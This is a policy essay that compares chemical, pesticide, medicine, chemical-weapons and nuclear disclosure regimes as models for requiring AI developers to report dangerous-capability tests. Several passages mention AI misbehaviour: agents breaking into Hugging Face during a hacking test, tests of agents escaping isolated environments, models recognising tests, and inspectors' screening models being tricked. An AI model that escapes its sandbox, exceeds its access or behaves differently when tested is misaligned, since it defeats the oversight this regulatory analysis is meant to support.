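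The public can see most of this material. EPA posts notices online if the company makes no claim of confidentiality. Under section 14 of the Act, the agency can generally release health and safety studies even when the company has marked them confidential, but it must still withhold details of how the company makes the chemical and the proportions of a mixture. These rules let the agency give workers and neighbours the results they need to protect themselves while withholding the manufacturing process, which is mostly what a competitor wants.

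Congress wanted the term "health and safety study" to cover more than formal research. EPA includes accident reports and exposure data, and treats the chemical's identity as part of the study. Few people could use a finding that a chemical causes cancer without knowing which chemical it was.

Companies have often tried to keep more information confidential. When DuPont submitted three unreported rat studies during the PFOA case, it claimed the chemicals' names as confidential business information, which is commercially valuable information that a regulator may receive but generally may not publish. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), testimony by Congress's audit office, found that industry claimed confidentiality for most of the data EPA collected under the Act, which limited how the data could be used. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most such claims and made many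 of them expire after ten years unless renewed.

### The parallel duty for pesticides

The Toxic Substances Control Act does not cover pesticides, but section 6(a)(2) of the federal pesticide law imposes a similar duty on any company with a registration, the licence needed to sell a pesticide. A company that obtains further factual information about unreasonable adverse effects must send it to EPA. Companies generally have 30 days to report a study and 15 days to report that a pesticide may have killed someone. They can report minor incidents in batches.

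The duty to report pesticide risks is stronger than section 8(e) because pesticides need a licence. A company must submit a set of safety studies before it can sell a pesticide, so it cannot avoid finding evidence of risk by declining to test. EPA can compare a new result with the studies it already has, demand more studies, and cancel the registration if the risks prove unreasonable. The public can see much of the safety data, though the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that companies have property rights in some of it. Frontier AI developers in the United States need no comparable licence, so a reporting duty for them would work more like section 8(e) unless Congress created such a licence.

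EPA also does not require a company to report a risk under section 8(e) if the company has already reported it on time under the pesticide law or another law that EPA administers. AI developers would benefit from the same arrangement if several states and the federal government all required reports.

### Declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not rely on companies to report on themselves. Many chemicals that can make weapons also have ordinary uses, so the treaty's 193 member states declare relevant plants and activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which sends inspectors. Each state obliges its own companies to supply the information. The treaty puts the chemicals of most concern on three lists, called schedules, and a plant's duties depend on what it handles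 and how much:

| Type of chemical | Example | Yearly amount above which a plant must be in a declaration | Yearly amount above which routine inspections apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin | 100 grams, for medical, pharmaceutical or other research | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
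| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

On a routine visit, inspectors compare what they find with what the state declared, much as nuclear inspectors do. They also check that the plant isn't secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice, and a Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours.

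A member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state made such a request in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because an accusation that inspectors failed to confirm would embarrass the accuser and might invite retaliation. A power like this may still deter cheating, but an AI regulator should not count on using it often. Routine access would be easier to use because it implies no accusation.

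The treaty protects company secrets through managed access. During a challenge inspection, those being inspected can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. If they keep something hidden, they must make a reasonable effort to show in another way that it has nothing to do with weapons. The organisation classifies the information it receives, its staff sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission hears disputes between the organisation and member states about leaks. Inspectors of AI models could adapt the limited sample test by running agreed questions on a model and reporting only whether it passed a threshold, without taking away the model or its answers.

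The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system is much better at finding undeclared production than new knowledge. A laboratory can make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical or other non-military research without appearing in a declaration. A newly invented poison is not on any schedule, although using it as a weapon would still break the treaty. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents decades before the member states added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. To add them, the states also had to publish which chemical structures the rule covered.

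### What a capability result gives away

Publishing a toxicity result seldom helps a poisoner, because many deadly substances are already well known and making or delivering one is harder than finding one. For example, the finding that PFOA crosses the placenta is almost useless to an attacker but matters a great deal to a pregnant worker.

There are exceptions, some involving AI. Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, once reversed a model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 potentially deadly ones, including the nerve agent VX. The model had been trained on publicly available data. Individually harmless toxicity results can therefore become more dangerous once a model has been trained on thousands of them, although someone would still have to make the molecules.

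Capability results vary much more in what they reveal. If a developer announces that an unreleased model can help experts design weapons, attackers learn that such help is possible and which company to steal from. A transcript of the model giving that help would teach them far more. If the result is an attack on encryption, attackers may be able to use it directly.

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the public see information about a chemical's hazards but not its manufacturing process. The same division would work reasonably well for the announcement but badly for an encryption flaw. Users need the name of the affected algorithm to protect themselves, just as they need the name of a toxic chemical, but hostile codebreakers would also learn from it where to look. Confidential reporting under a rule like section 8(e) would therefore be easier to justify for AI than EPA's practice of publishing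 most of what it receives. The Convention's handling of secrets is a better model for the most dangerous results.

Toxicologists also broadly agree on how to test for tumours and birth defects, so EPA can list effects that companies must report without weighing them against other evidence. AI researchers have fewer settled methods, and the two biology trials of 2026 gave very different results on how much models help novices. A regulator could still write a short list of results that developers must report. It might include a controlled trial in which a model significantly improves people's performance on a weapons-related task, or a test in which an agent gets out of its isolated environment. EPA learned in the years before 1991 that companies left to weigh evidence of risk for themselves may find reasons not to report it.

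## Medicines: registered trials, published results and access to the data

Drug companies have to tell regulators much more than chemical companies do, because they need approval to sell a medicine. But for decades, doctors and patients saw only the trial results that companies and researchers chose to publish. One antidepressant trial did much to change that.

### Study 329

In the mid-1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. In Study 329, twelve psychiatric centres gave 275 patients either paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective".

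The trial's protocol, the plan written beforehand, set out two primary and six secondary measures of success. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo on any of them. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) found that the article's only significant results came from four other measures, which appeared in no version of the protocol. According to the company's internal report, these measures came from an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this and received none.

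The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was better informed than doctors were. GSK had given the agency the results of all its paediatric trials, according to Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), a law firm's newsletter. An FDA reviewer called Study 329 a "failed trial" in 2002. That year, American doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, according to a New York Attorney General figure repeated in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015). The FDA had not approved the drug for patients that young, but GSK claimed in its marketing that Study 329 showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

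Eliot Spitzer, the New York Attorney General, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud in June 2004, alleging that it had suppressed data from at least four paroxetine trials (Dyer, 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*). GSK settled within three months for $2.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The more important terms required GSK to release its study reports on paroxetine in children and to keep an online register for ten years, with summaries of all the trials it had sponsored since late December 2000 (CMAJ, 2004). In 2012 it pleaded guilty to federal charges that included illegally promoting paroxetine for under-18s and failing to report safety data on a diabetes drug to the FDA.

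Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed Study 329 after GSK declined to correct the article. They studied the data on individual patients and, after negotiation, about 77,000 pages of case forms through GSK's remote computer system. Scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, but the protocol treated a difference of 4 points as clinically meaningful. Patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* reports that the original investigators had recorded some of these events under milder labels such as "mood lability", and that the reanalysis team worked from the original forms of about a third of the participants.

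Two of the reanalysts had worked as experts for people suing GSK, and GSK denied that the 2001 article was misleading. But the team followed GSK's own protocol and published its data so others could check the work. A public register would have revealed the suppressed trials, and a public protocol would have revealed the change of measures, but the team needed patients' records to find the mislabelled suicidal behaviour.

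### What the regulator receives

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must send the FDA full reports of its trials along with data on individual patients. The FDA's statisticians can then run their own analyses. No American regulator receives anything like this from AI developers.

Drug companies must report some information without waiting until they apply for approval. If a patient in a trial has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must tell FDA and the doctors testing the drug within 15 calendar days. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, it must tell FDA within seven days. The 15-day deadline can also apply to animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people. The European Union uses the same two deadlines for reactions in trials.

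The seven-day American deadline runs from when the company first receives the information, but the 15-day deadline runs from when the company decides that the information qualifies, which leaves room for delay. An AI law would do better to start its deadline when the company receives the information. OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare breach 29 days before the company told the Australian government, and a deadline that depended on the company's decision might not have started for much of that time.

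Regulators can also receive too many urgent reports for them to be useful. FDA tightened its definition of a reportable event in 2010 because companies were reporting events that a patient's illness could easily explain. Jarow and colleagues at FDA later audited 160 urgent reports from cancer drug trials and judged only 22 of them informative. Companies risk much more by failing to send an important report than by sending a pointless one. An office that collected reports from AI developers would probably be sent too many as well, unless the law gave clear examples of what not to send.

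### What the public receives

A 1997 US law required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious diseases. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) notes that compliance with such laws was incomplete. Medical journals had more success. In June 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline To Create Web Site To List Results of All Clinical Trials* (KFF Health News) reported that editors of 12 leading medical publications were planning to consider only registered trials for publication. Their rule took effect in 2005, and between May and October of that year the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose by 73%.

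Journals could do this because researchers need publications for their careers and companies need them to persuade doctors. AI developers publish their test results on their own websites, so no editor has similar power over them.

Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which requires trials to be registered and their results reported. The Act covers most US-linked trials of drugs and medical devices that FDA regulates, but not Phase 1 trials (the first small safety tests in people) or small feasibility studies of devices. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that both good and bad results must go on the register, whether or not FDA has approved the product. Companies can get extra time for products not yet approved.

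| Duty in the United States | Who learns | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction in a trial | FDA | 7 days after the company hears of it |
| Report another serious and unexpected reaction | FDA and the doctors testing the drug | 15 days after the company decides that it qualifies |
| Register a trial | The public | 21 days after the first participant enrols |
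| Post a summary of the results | The public | One year after the last measurement of the main outcome |

Each trial has a single responsible party, so a company cannot blame a partner if the results are late. The FDA can fine that party more than $10,000 for each day of delay. The same party is responsible for the accuracy of the register entry. The health department took until 2016 to write the detailed rules that settled which trials the law covers.

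### How well companies and universities comply

The most thorough study of compliance with these rules is *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, Lancet, 2020). It used a copy of the whole register downloaded in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors, the organisations in charge of the trials, had posted results for 63.8% of them, and on time for 40.9%. Companies complied more often than universities. Sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few, probably because they have staff and procedures for reporting. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time.

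Reporting has improved since, but estimates of the share of trials with missing results differ. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers (FDA, 2026). *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026), from the campaign group TranspariMED, cites an independent tracker that puts the missing share at 21.5%. The share was 36% in 2019, although these counts may not use the same method.

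FDA has apparently never fined anyone under these rules. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019. By April 2026, FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* still listed no penalties in July. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for fines, FDA refused but agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

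FDA says it prefers voluntary compliance. TranspariMED blames the law's drafting, which forces officials to search each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. Its founder, Till Bruckner, expects the reminders to bring out hundreds of missing results, because similar letters have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks FDA should simply impose fines. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, began enforcing the EU's publication rules in 2026, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

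Companies seem to comply better when a regulator has asked for a particular study. FDA often approves drugs on the understanding that the company will carry out further studies. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published most of the results, according to a paper described in RAPS's *Study* (2026), a news item from a society of regulatory professionals. The comparison isn't exact, but the difference is what one would expect, because FDA knows which studies are due and the company has a product on the market to protect.

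The register still makes missing results visible, which EPA's reporting rules for chemicals did not, because studies are registered before their results are known. In 1991 EPA knew that chemical companies were withholding studies but could not say how many, because nobody had a list of the studies they had done. DeVito and colleagues could identify every overdue trial on their list and its sponsor without a leak or a lawsuit. They also set up a public website that updates the list daily.

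This works only if researchers register the trial and the law covers it. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had registered only 64% of 1,091 trials before the trials began. Another paper, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, counted 1,468 trials without results on the American register. Only four of them came under the American law as the tracker then applied it, though a US court ruling of February 2020 probably extended the duty to report results to many more. The outside count is also incomplete because the register does not publish whether a trial is part of an application to the FDA, so DeVito and colleagues had to leave out trials whose legal status depended on this.

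### Study reports, patient data and the European courts

A trial's summary on a register might run to a few pages, while the full study report a company writes for regulators can run to thousands. In 2007 two researchers in Copenhagen asked the European Medicines Agency for the full reports on two diet drugs. The agency refused in order to protect the companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, inspected the reports and found no commercial secrets in them. In 2010 the agency changed its policy and began releasing study reports on request.

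The European Medicines Agency adopted a second policy in 2014, under which it publishes the main study reports once it has finished assessing a medicine, without waiting for a request. Companies can propose deletions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. The policy left patient-level data for a later phase. The agency suspended most of this work in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed it in 2023.

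Several companies went to court to stop the releases. PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, argued that its entire study report was confidential because a competitor could use it as a guide to winning approval for a rival drug. MSD Animal Health made a similar argument about safety studies of a veterinary medicine. The EU's General Court ruled against both in 2018. An adviser to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, then sided with the companies, but the court dismissed their appeals in January 2020.

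The judges held that EU law does not oblige the agency to presume that study reports are confidential. To keep material confidential, a company must identify particular passages and explain how releasing them would cause it reasonably foreseeable harm. Under the same standard, an AI developer could not withhold an entire test report just by marking it confidential, but it might be able to withhold a passage describing its training methods.

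These cases concerned commercial harm, however. The EU's law on access to documents has a separate exception for public security, which no public interest in disclosure can override. Instructions for getting weapons advice from a model would surely fall under it, so the rulings are less useful as precedents for disclosing the most dangerous results than for disclosing ordinary ones.

American law is less settled. The FDA has recently been publishing the letters it sends when it declines to approve a drug. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that releasing them for unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations (RAPS's *Expert* (2026)). A company that loses a trade secret through forced disclosure may also have a constitutional claim to compensation.

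Researchers who need patient-level data usually have to get it from companies, often through an intermediary. The best-known intermediary is the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project. It began in 2011 with Medtronic, a device maker facing criticism over a protein that surgeons use to make bones fuse. Medtronic handed over its trial data, and Yale commissioned two teams to analyse it separately. Neither team found that the protein had a clinically meaningful advantage over the usual bone graft.

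Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014 and gave the project full authority to decide who could use the company's data. A researcher submits a proposal, which the project reviews and later publishes. If the project approves it, the researcher signs an agreement not to try to identify patients, and normally works on a secure system that doesn't allow anyone to download the data. In the Study 329 reanalysis, by contrast, GSK approved each user and ran the system. Reviewers who don't depend on a company's goodwill are better placed to give its critics access to the data.

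A body like YODA could give outsiders access to the logs and transcripts of AI tests. It would have to vet applicants for security risks as well as scientific merit, and even a secure system would not stop researchers from remembering a dangerous method. Participation in YODA is voluntary, so a company that wants to keep damaging data private can decline to take part. The EU's Digital Services Act instead gives approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms.

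### Registering dangerous-capability tests

Outsiders see only the capability tests that an AI developer chooses to describe, so they cannot tell what it has left out. A register of planned tests could help. Before a test began, the developer would enter the model, the question, the method, the expected finishing date and the result that would count as alarming. If the date passed without a result, a regulator would know which result to ask for.

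The most useful part of registration might be defining in advance what counts as an alarming result. A developer that has already seen a worrying score can find reasons to call the threshold too strict, and it has a strong motive to do so when the model is ready for release. If the threshold were registered, the developer could still change it but would have to explain why.

Human uplift trials would be easiest to register because, like drug trials, they have participants, a control group and clear dates. Hong and colleagues registered theirs in advance. Automated tests would be harder to register because developers run them repeatedly on successive versions of a model, often at little cost. Requiring a form for each run would overwhelm the regulator. A law could require registration only for uplift trials, expert red-teaming and any test that a developer plans to rely on when deciding whether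 to release a model. For other tests, it could require automatic logs that the developer cannot edit. Developers might still try a test informally and register it only if they liked the result, so inspectors would need to compare the logs with the register.

The deadlines would have to be much shorter than in medicine. A drug stays the same for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, so a result that arrives a year later could describe a model that nobody uses. A deadline of a few weeks would be more sensible.

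Publishing the register would be risky because a missing result could itself give attackers useful information. If a developer announced a test of whether its model could break a widely used form of encryption and then posted no result, attackers would reasonably suspect that the test had succeeded. In medicine, by contrast, a missing result is mostly a problem for patients and doctors.

The regulator could keep sensitive entries confidential and publish only the number of overdue results for each developer. This would give up much of what made ClinicalTrials.gov useful, because outsiders could no longer check the register themselves. Enforcement would depend on the regulator's willingness to act, and FDA's record on fines is discouraging. Letting a few vetted researchers audit the confidential register would restore some of the outside pressure.

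Registration also does little to ensure that developers report unexpected findings. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. If that test had been registered, a regulator would have expected a score, and a developer could have supplied one without mentioning the break-in. Unexpected findings need a separate reporting duty with a short deadline, like the one for unexpected reactions in drug trials.

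The biggest difference is that medicines, like pesticides, need approval before sale and most AI models do not. Drug companies have to run trials anyway, so registration adds little to their burden, but an AI developer could avoid registration by not testing.

Congress could fix this without licensing AI models. It could name a minimum set of tests and require developers to file the results with a regulator before releasing a model. The developer could still release the model whatever the results, but the regulator would notice a missing test in time to ask about it. The rule would also have to apply before extensive internal use, because some of the most capable models never reach the public.

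## Nuclear technology: secret research, declared research and reported defects

Nuclear operators need a licence, as drug companies do, but nuclear law must also address research that could help someone build a weapon. It imposes three separate duties. People must keep some research secret, governments must declare other research to international inspectors, and companies must report defects and accidents to a regulator. An AI law could borrow any one of these duties without the other two.

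### Research that is secret from the start

Nuclear secrecy began as a voluntary arrangement among scientists. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions because he feared they could lead to a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. From 1940 American physicists sent papers on fission to a committee of the National Research Council, and journals held back the sensitive ones. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. A result missing from a public register of AI tests might be similarly revealing.

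Congress made secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't mention who produced the information, so a private citizen's idea can be secret from the moment it exists, which lawyers call "born secret". Under the Invention Secrecy Act, by contrast, the government has to issue an order for each patent application it wants to keep secret.

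The government tested this power in 1979 against The Progressive, a political monthly in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials decided that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

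In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin set out both sides' arguments. The magazine argued that the information was already public, that foreign governments either had it or could get it, and that a court should not censor the press in peacetime on the basis of conjecture. The government conceded that some of the information was public but said that collecting and explaining it in one place could do harm that the scattered facts did not. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who gave evidence for the government, said that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article.

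Warren agreed with Bethe. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from following false leads. He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, and that no nuclear physicist had noticed the mistake for about a year.

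Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct the error, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He distinguished the case from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision to let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because those papers were historical and no specific statute had prohibited their publication.

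Warren first offered mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and people from the media, all with security clearance. The editors refused to negotiate over their First Amendment rights, according to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). He then issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication until a full trial.

The case never went to trial. In September a small newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur weapons researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case because it no longer had a secret to protect. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal without giving reasons, and the magazine published the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive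 Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent. The precedent is weak because no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

The injunction kept the article out of print for about six months, and other people worked out the same information during that time. AI findings could be at least as hard to contain, because two companies separately found encryption weaknesses in 2026. Secrecy can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay, but a law that relied on secrecy alone would often fail.

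A transcript in which an AI model works out part of a nuclear bomb's design would presumably already be Restricted Data, but Congress would have to create a new category for transcripts about making a virus or breaking encryption. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this problem when it told Warren that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might one day produce knowledge that was too dangerous to publish but raised questions the public needed to discuss.

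Even if Congress could constitutionally classify AI research, the government might learn nothing new by doing so. The provisions that Warren applied forbid people to pass on Restricted Data, but they don't require anyone who works it out to tell the government.

### Research that governments must declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors once concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme despite accepting inspections. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA says aims to provide assurance about undeclared as well as declared activities.

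Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a government must give the location and a general description of research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. If a government laboratory tested a new enrichment centrifuge with a harmless gas, the government would have to declare the research. For private research outside its control, the government only has to make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information, and only for enrichment, reprocessing and some work on radioactive waste. It must also describe its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, with updates every May.

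These declarations cover what researchers are working on and where, but not what they have found. An AI developer could similarly have declared that a team was testing whether its models could break encryption. The US government would then have known to ask about the work before the results arrived in 2026, and the declaration, if leaked, would have been much less useful to an attacker than the method itself.

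The Protocol exempts theoretical and basic scientific research. The same exemption would leave a serious gap in an AI law because an attack on encryption, for example, may be pure mathematics until somebody uses it. An AI law would do better to define the research it covers by the capability being tested than by how close the work is to practical use.

Countries with nuclear weapons negotiated lighter duties under the Protocol. The UK government agreed to declare fuel-cycle research only if it has some connection with a country that has no nuclear weapons. Even so, the United States' decision to sign significantly helped persuade many other countries to accept the Protocol early, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a US government analysis. An international AI agreement would probably need the countries with the leading developers to set a similar example.

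The Protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those where they routinely count nuclear material. They may not use it to check every declaration systematically. They can visit a declared research laboratory to resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, but they must normally let the government explain first. They must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with their reasons. Two hours is enough to see another building at a nuclear site they are already inspecting, and in exceptional cases they can give less.

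At a research laboratory, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, take samples from surfaces or the air, and examine relevant production and shipping records. Even tiny traces of uranium can contradict a claim that a laboratory never used any. If the government cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way.

A government can also ask for managed access, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to protect trade secrets or information that would help someone else build a weapon. The second reason matters because the agency recruits inspectors from many countries, and a visit should not teach them how to enrich uranium. The arrangements must still give inspectors credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency must also have rules for handling confidential information and dealing with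 leaks.

An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, since its inspectors might find a working attack while checking whether a developer had declared its research. The regulator could let inspectors confirm a project's subject, dates and scale before deciding whether anyone needed to read the results. However, unlike work with uranium, which can leave detectable traces, AI research may leave inspectors nothing to find if the developer deletes its test logs.

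### Defects and events that companies must report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. It requires companies to report faulty equipment and problems that occur while a plant is running.

NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), known as Part 21, requires directors and senior officers to notify the agency when they obtain information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. They must also report breaches of safety rules that pose such a hazard. The duty applies to companies that run plants and to those that supply safety-related parts, designs and testing services.

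A company has 60 days to evaluate a possible defect and must send an interim report if it needs longer. It then has five working days to inform a director or senior officer, who has two days to notify the NRC and 30 to send a written report. A company that used all the time available could take nearly ten weeks to give its first notice, and an AI developer might release a new model and withdraw it in less time. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, well within this timetable.

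The 60 days also start only when the company finishes the document that first identifies the problem, so it can delay the deadline by taking longer to write the document. American chemical law avoids this by treating what employees know as known to the company.

Other parts of the rules would suit AI better. A supplier that cannot judge whether a fault is dangerous must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. Suppliers must also keep a list of customers for ten years. An AI developer that discovered a flaw in its safeguards could warn the businesses that built products on its model, although it could not trace everyone who had downloaded a model with publicly available weights. The NRC can inspect companies' records of fault evaluations, including those in which a company decided it had nothing to report. A director who knowingly fails to notify the agency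 faces a personal fine.

Plant operators have much less time to report events. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets these deadlines among others:

| Event at a nuclear plant | Deadline for telling the NRC |
|---|---|
| The operator declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| The plant's operating rules require it to begin shutting down | 4 hours |
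| The operator plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about an event affecting health, safety or the environment | 4 hours |
| The plant's condition, including its main safety barriers, has seriously deteriorated | 8 hours |
| The plant is in a condition that nobody had analysed and that significantly reduces safety | 8 hours |

Operators must also report events that they discover up to three years after they happen. During an event, they must immediately report new information, including anything about the plant's behaviour "that is not understood". An AI law could copy this last rule almost word for word. Such a rule might have covered the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026.

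The NRC usually posts event notices on its website by the next business day, according to NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024), in which its staff proposed dropping six types of non-emergency report, including those about news releases. The industry had asked in 2018 to end all non-emergency reports. The staff argued that the six types were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt response or reached the agency in other ways, and estimated the net benefit at about $3.7 million. One staff member formally objected that the change would make the agency less open and shift work to its inspectors.

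NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) records that the agency later merged the proposal into a wider rule under a 2025 presidential order to reform the NRC. In September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. Reporting duties can shrink when an industry has a good record and regulators find the reports tedious.

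### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC doesn't rely on companies' reports alone. It assigned 20 resident inspectors to nuclear plants in 1978 and had inspectors at every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 sped up the expansion.

Each plant has at least two resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed known problems. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to the inspectors. The NRC limits each posting to seven years and discourages inspectors from socialising with plant staff, because people who spend years together may start to excuse each other's mistakes.

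In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, but it kept the two inspectors at each plant. It will also inspect remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

An AI regulator could also afford resident inspectors, because there are few frontier developers. Placing two at each of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025 would take 14 inspectors, whereas the NRC has about 150. A resident inspector at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs of May with the alarm of 27 June, because the job would have included reading reports from different teams. However, the inspectors would need to understand research that changes every few months, and the developers would be trying to hire the same people.

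### What inspectors could observe at an AI developer

Nuclear inspection works partly because making weapons material takes unusual equipment, large facilities and a substance that inspectors can weigh. AI research has some physical requirements too. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that few factories make the chips. But a model is software that can be copied, and although a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, someone with a copy could run it on a few. The largest publicly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can easily prove that they have deleted every copy.

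Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. He and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed such a ban. His catalogue of 28 measures is still useful for a disclosure law, because inspectors would have to observe much of the same activity. These are some of the possibilities:

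| What inspectors examine | What they might learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code, experiment logs and research documents, screened by an AI model | Whether a project belongs to a category covered by the law | Making sure that the screening covers everything and that nobody has tricked the screening model |
| Prompts, tool use and answers when staff run models | Whether people or AI agents are doing undeclared research | Users or models can disguise the work |
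| Power and memory use of AI chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | Research may need few chips and look like ordinary work |
| Abilities of finished models | Whether a model has improved in ways that declared work does not explain | Models may recognise tests, and researchers cannot reliably predict normal progress |
| Interviews and signed statements from several employees | Whether the company has undeclared projects | A well-organised company can coordinate its answers |

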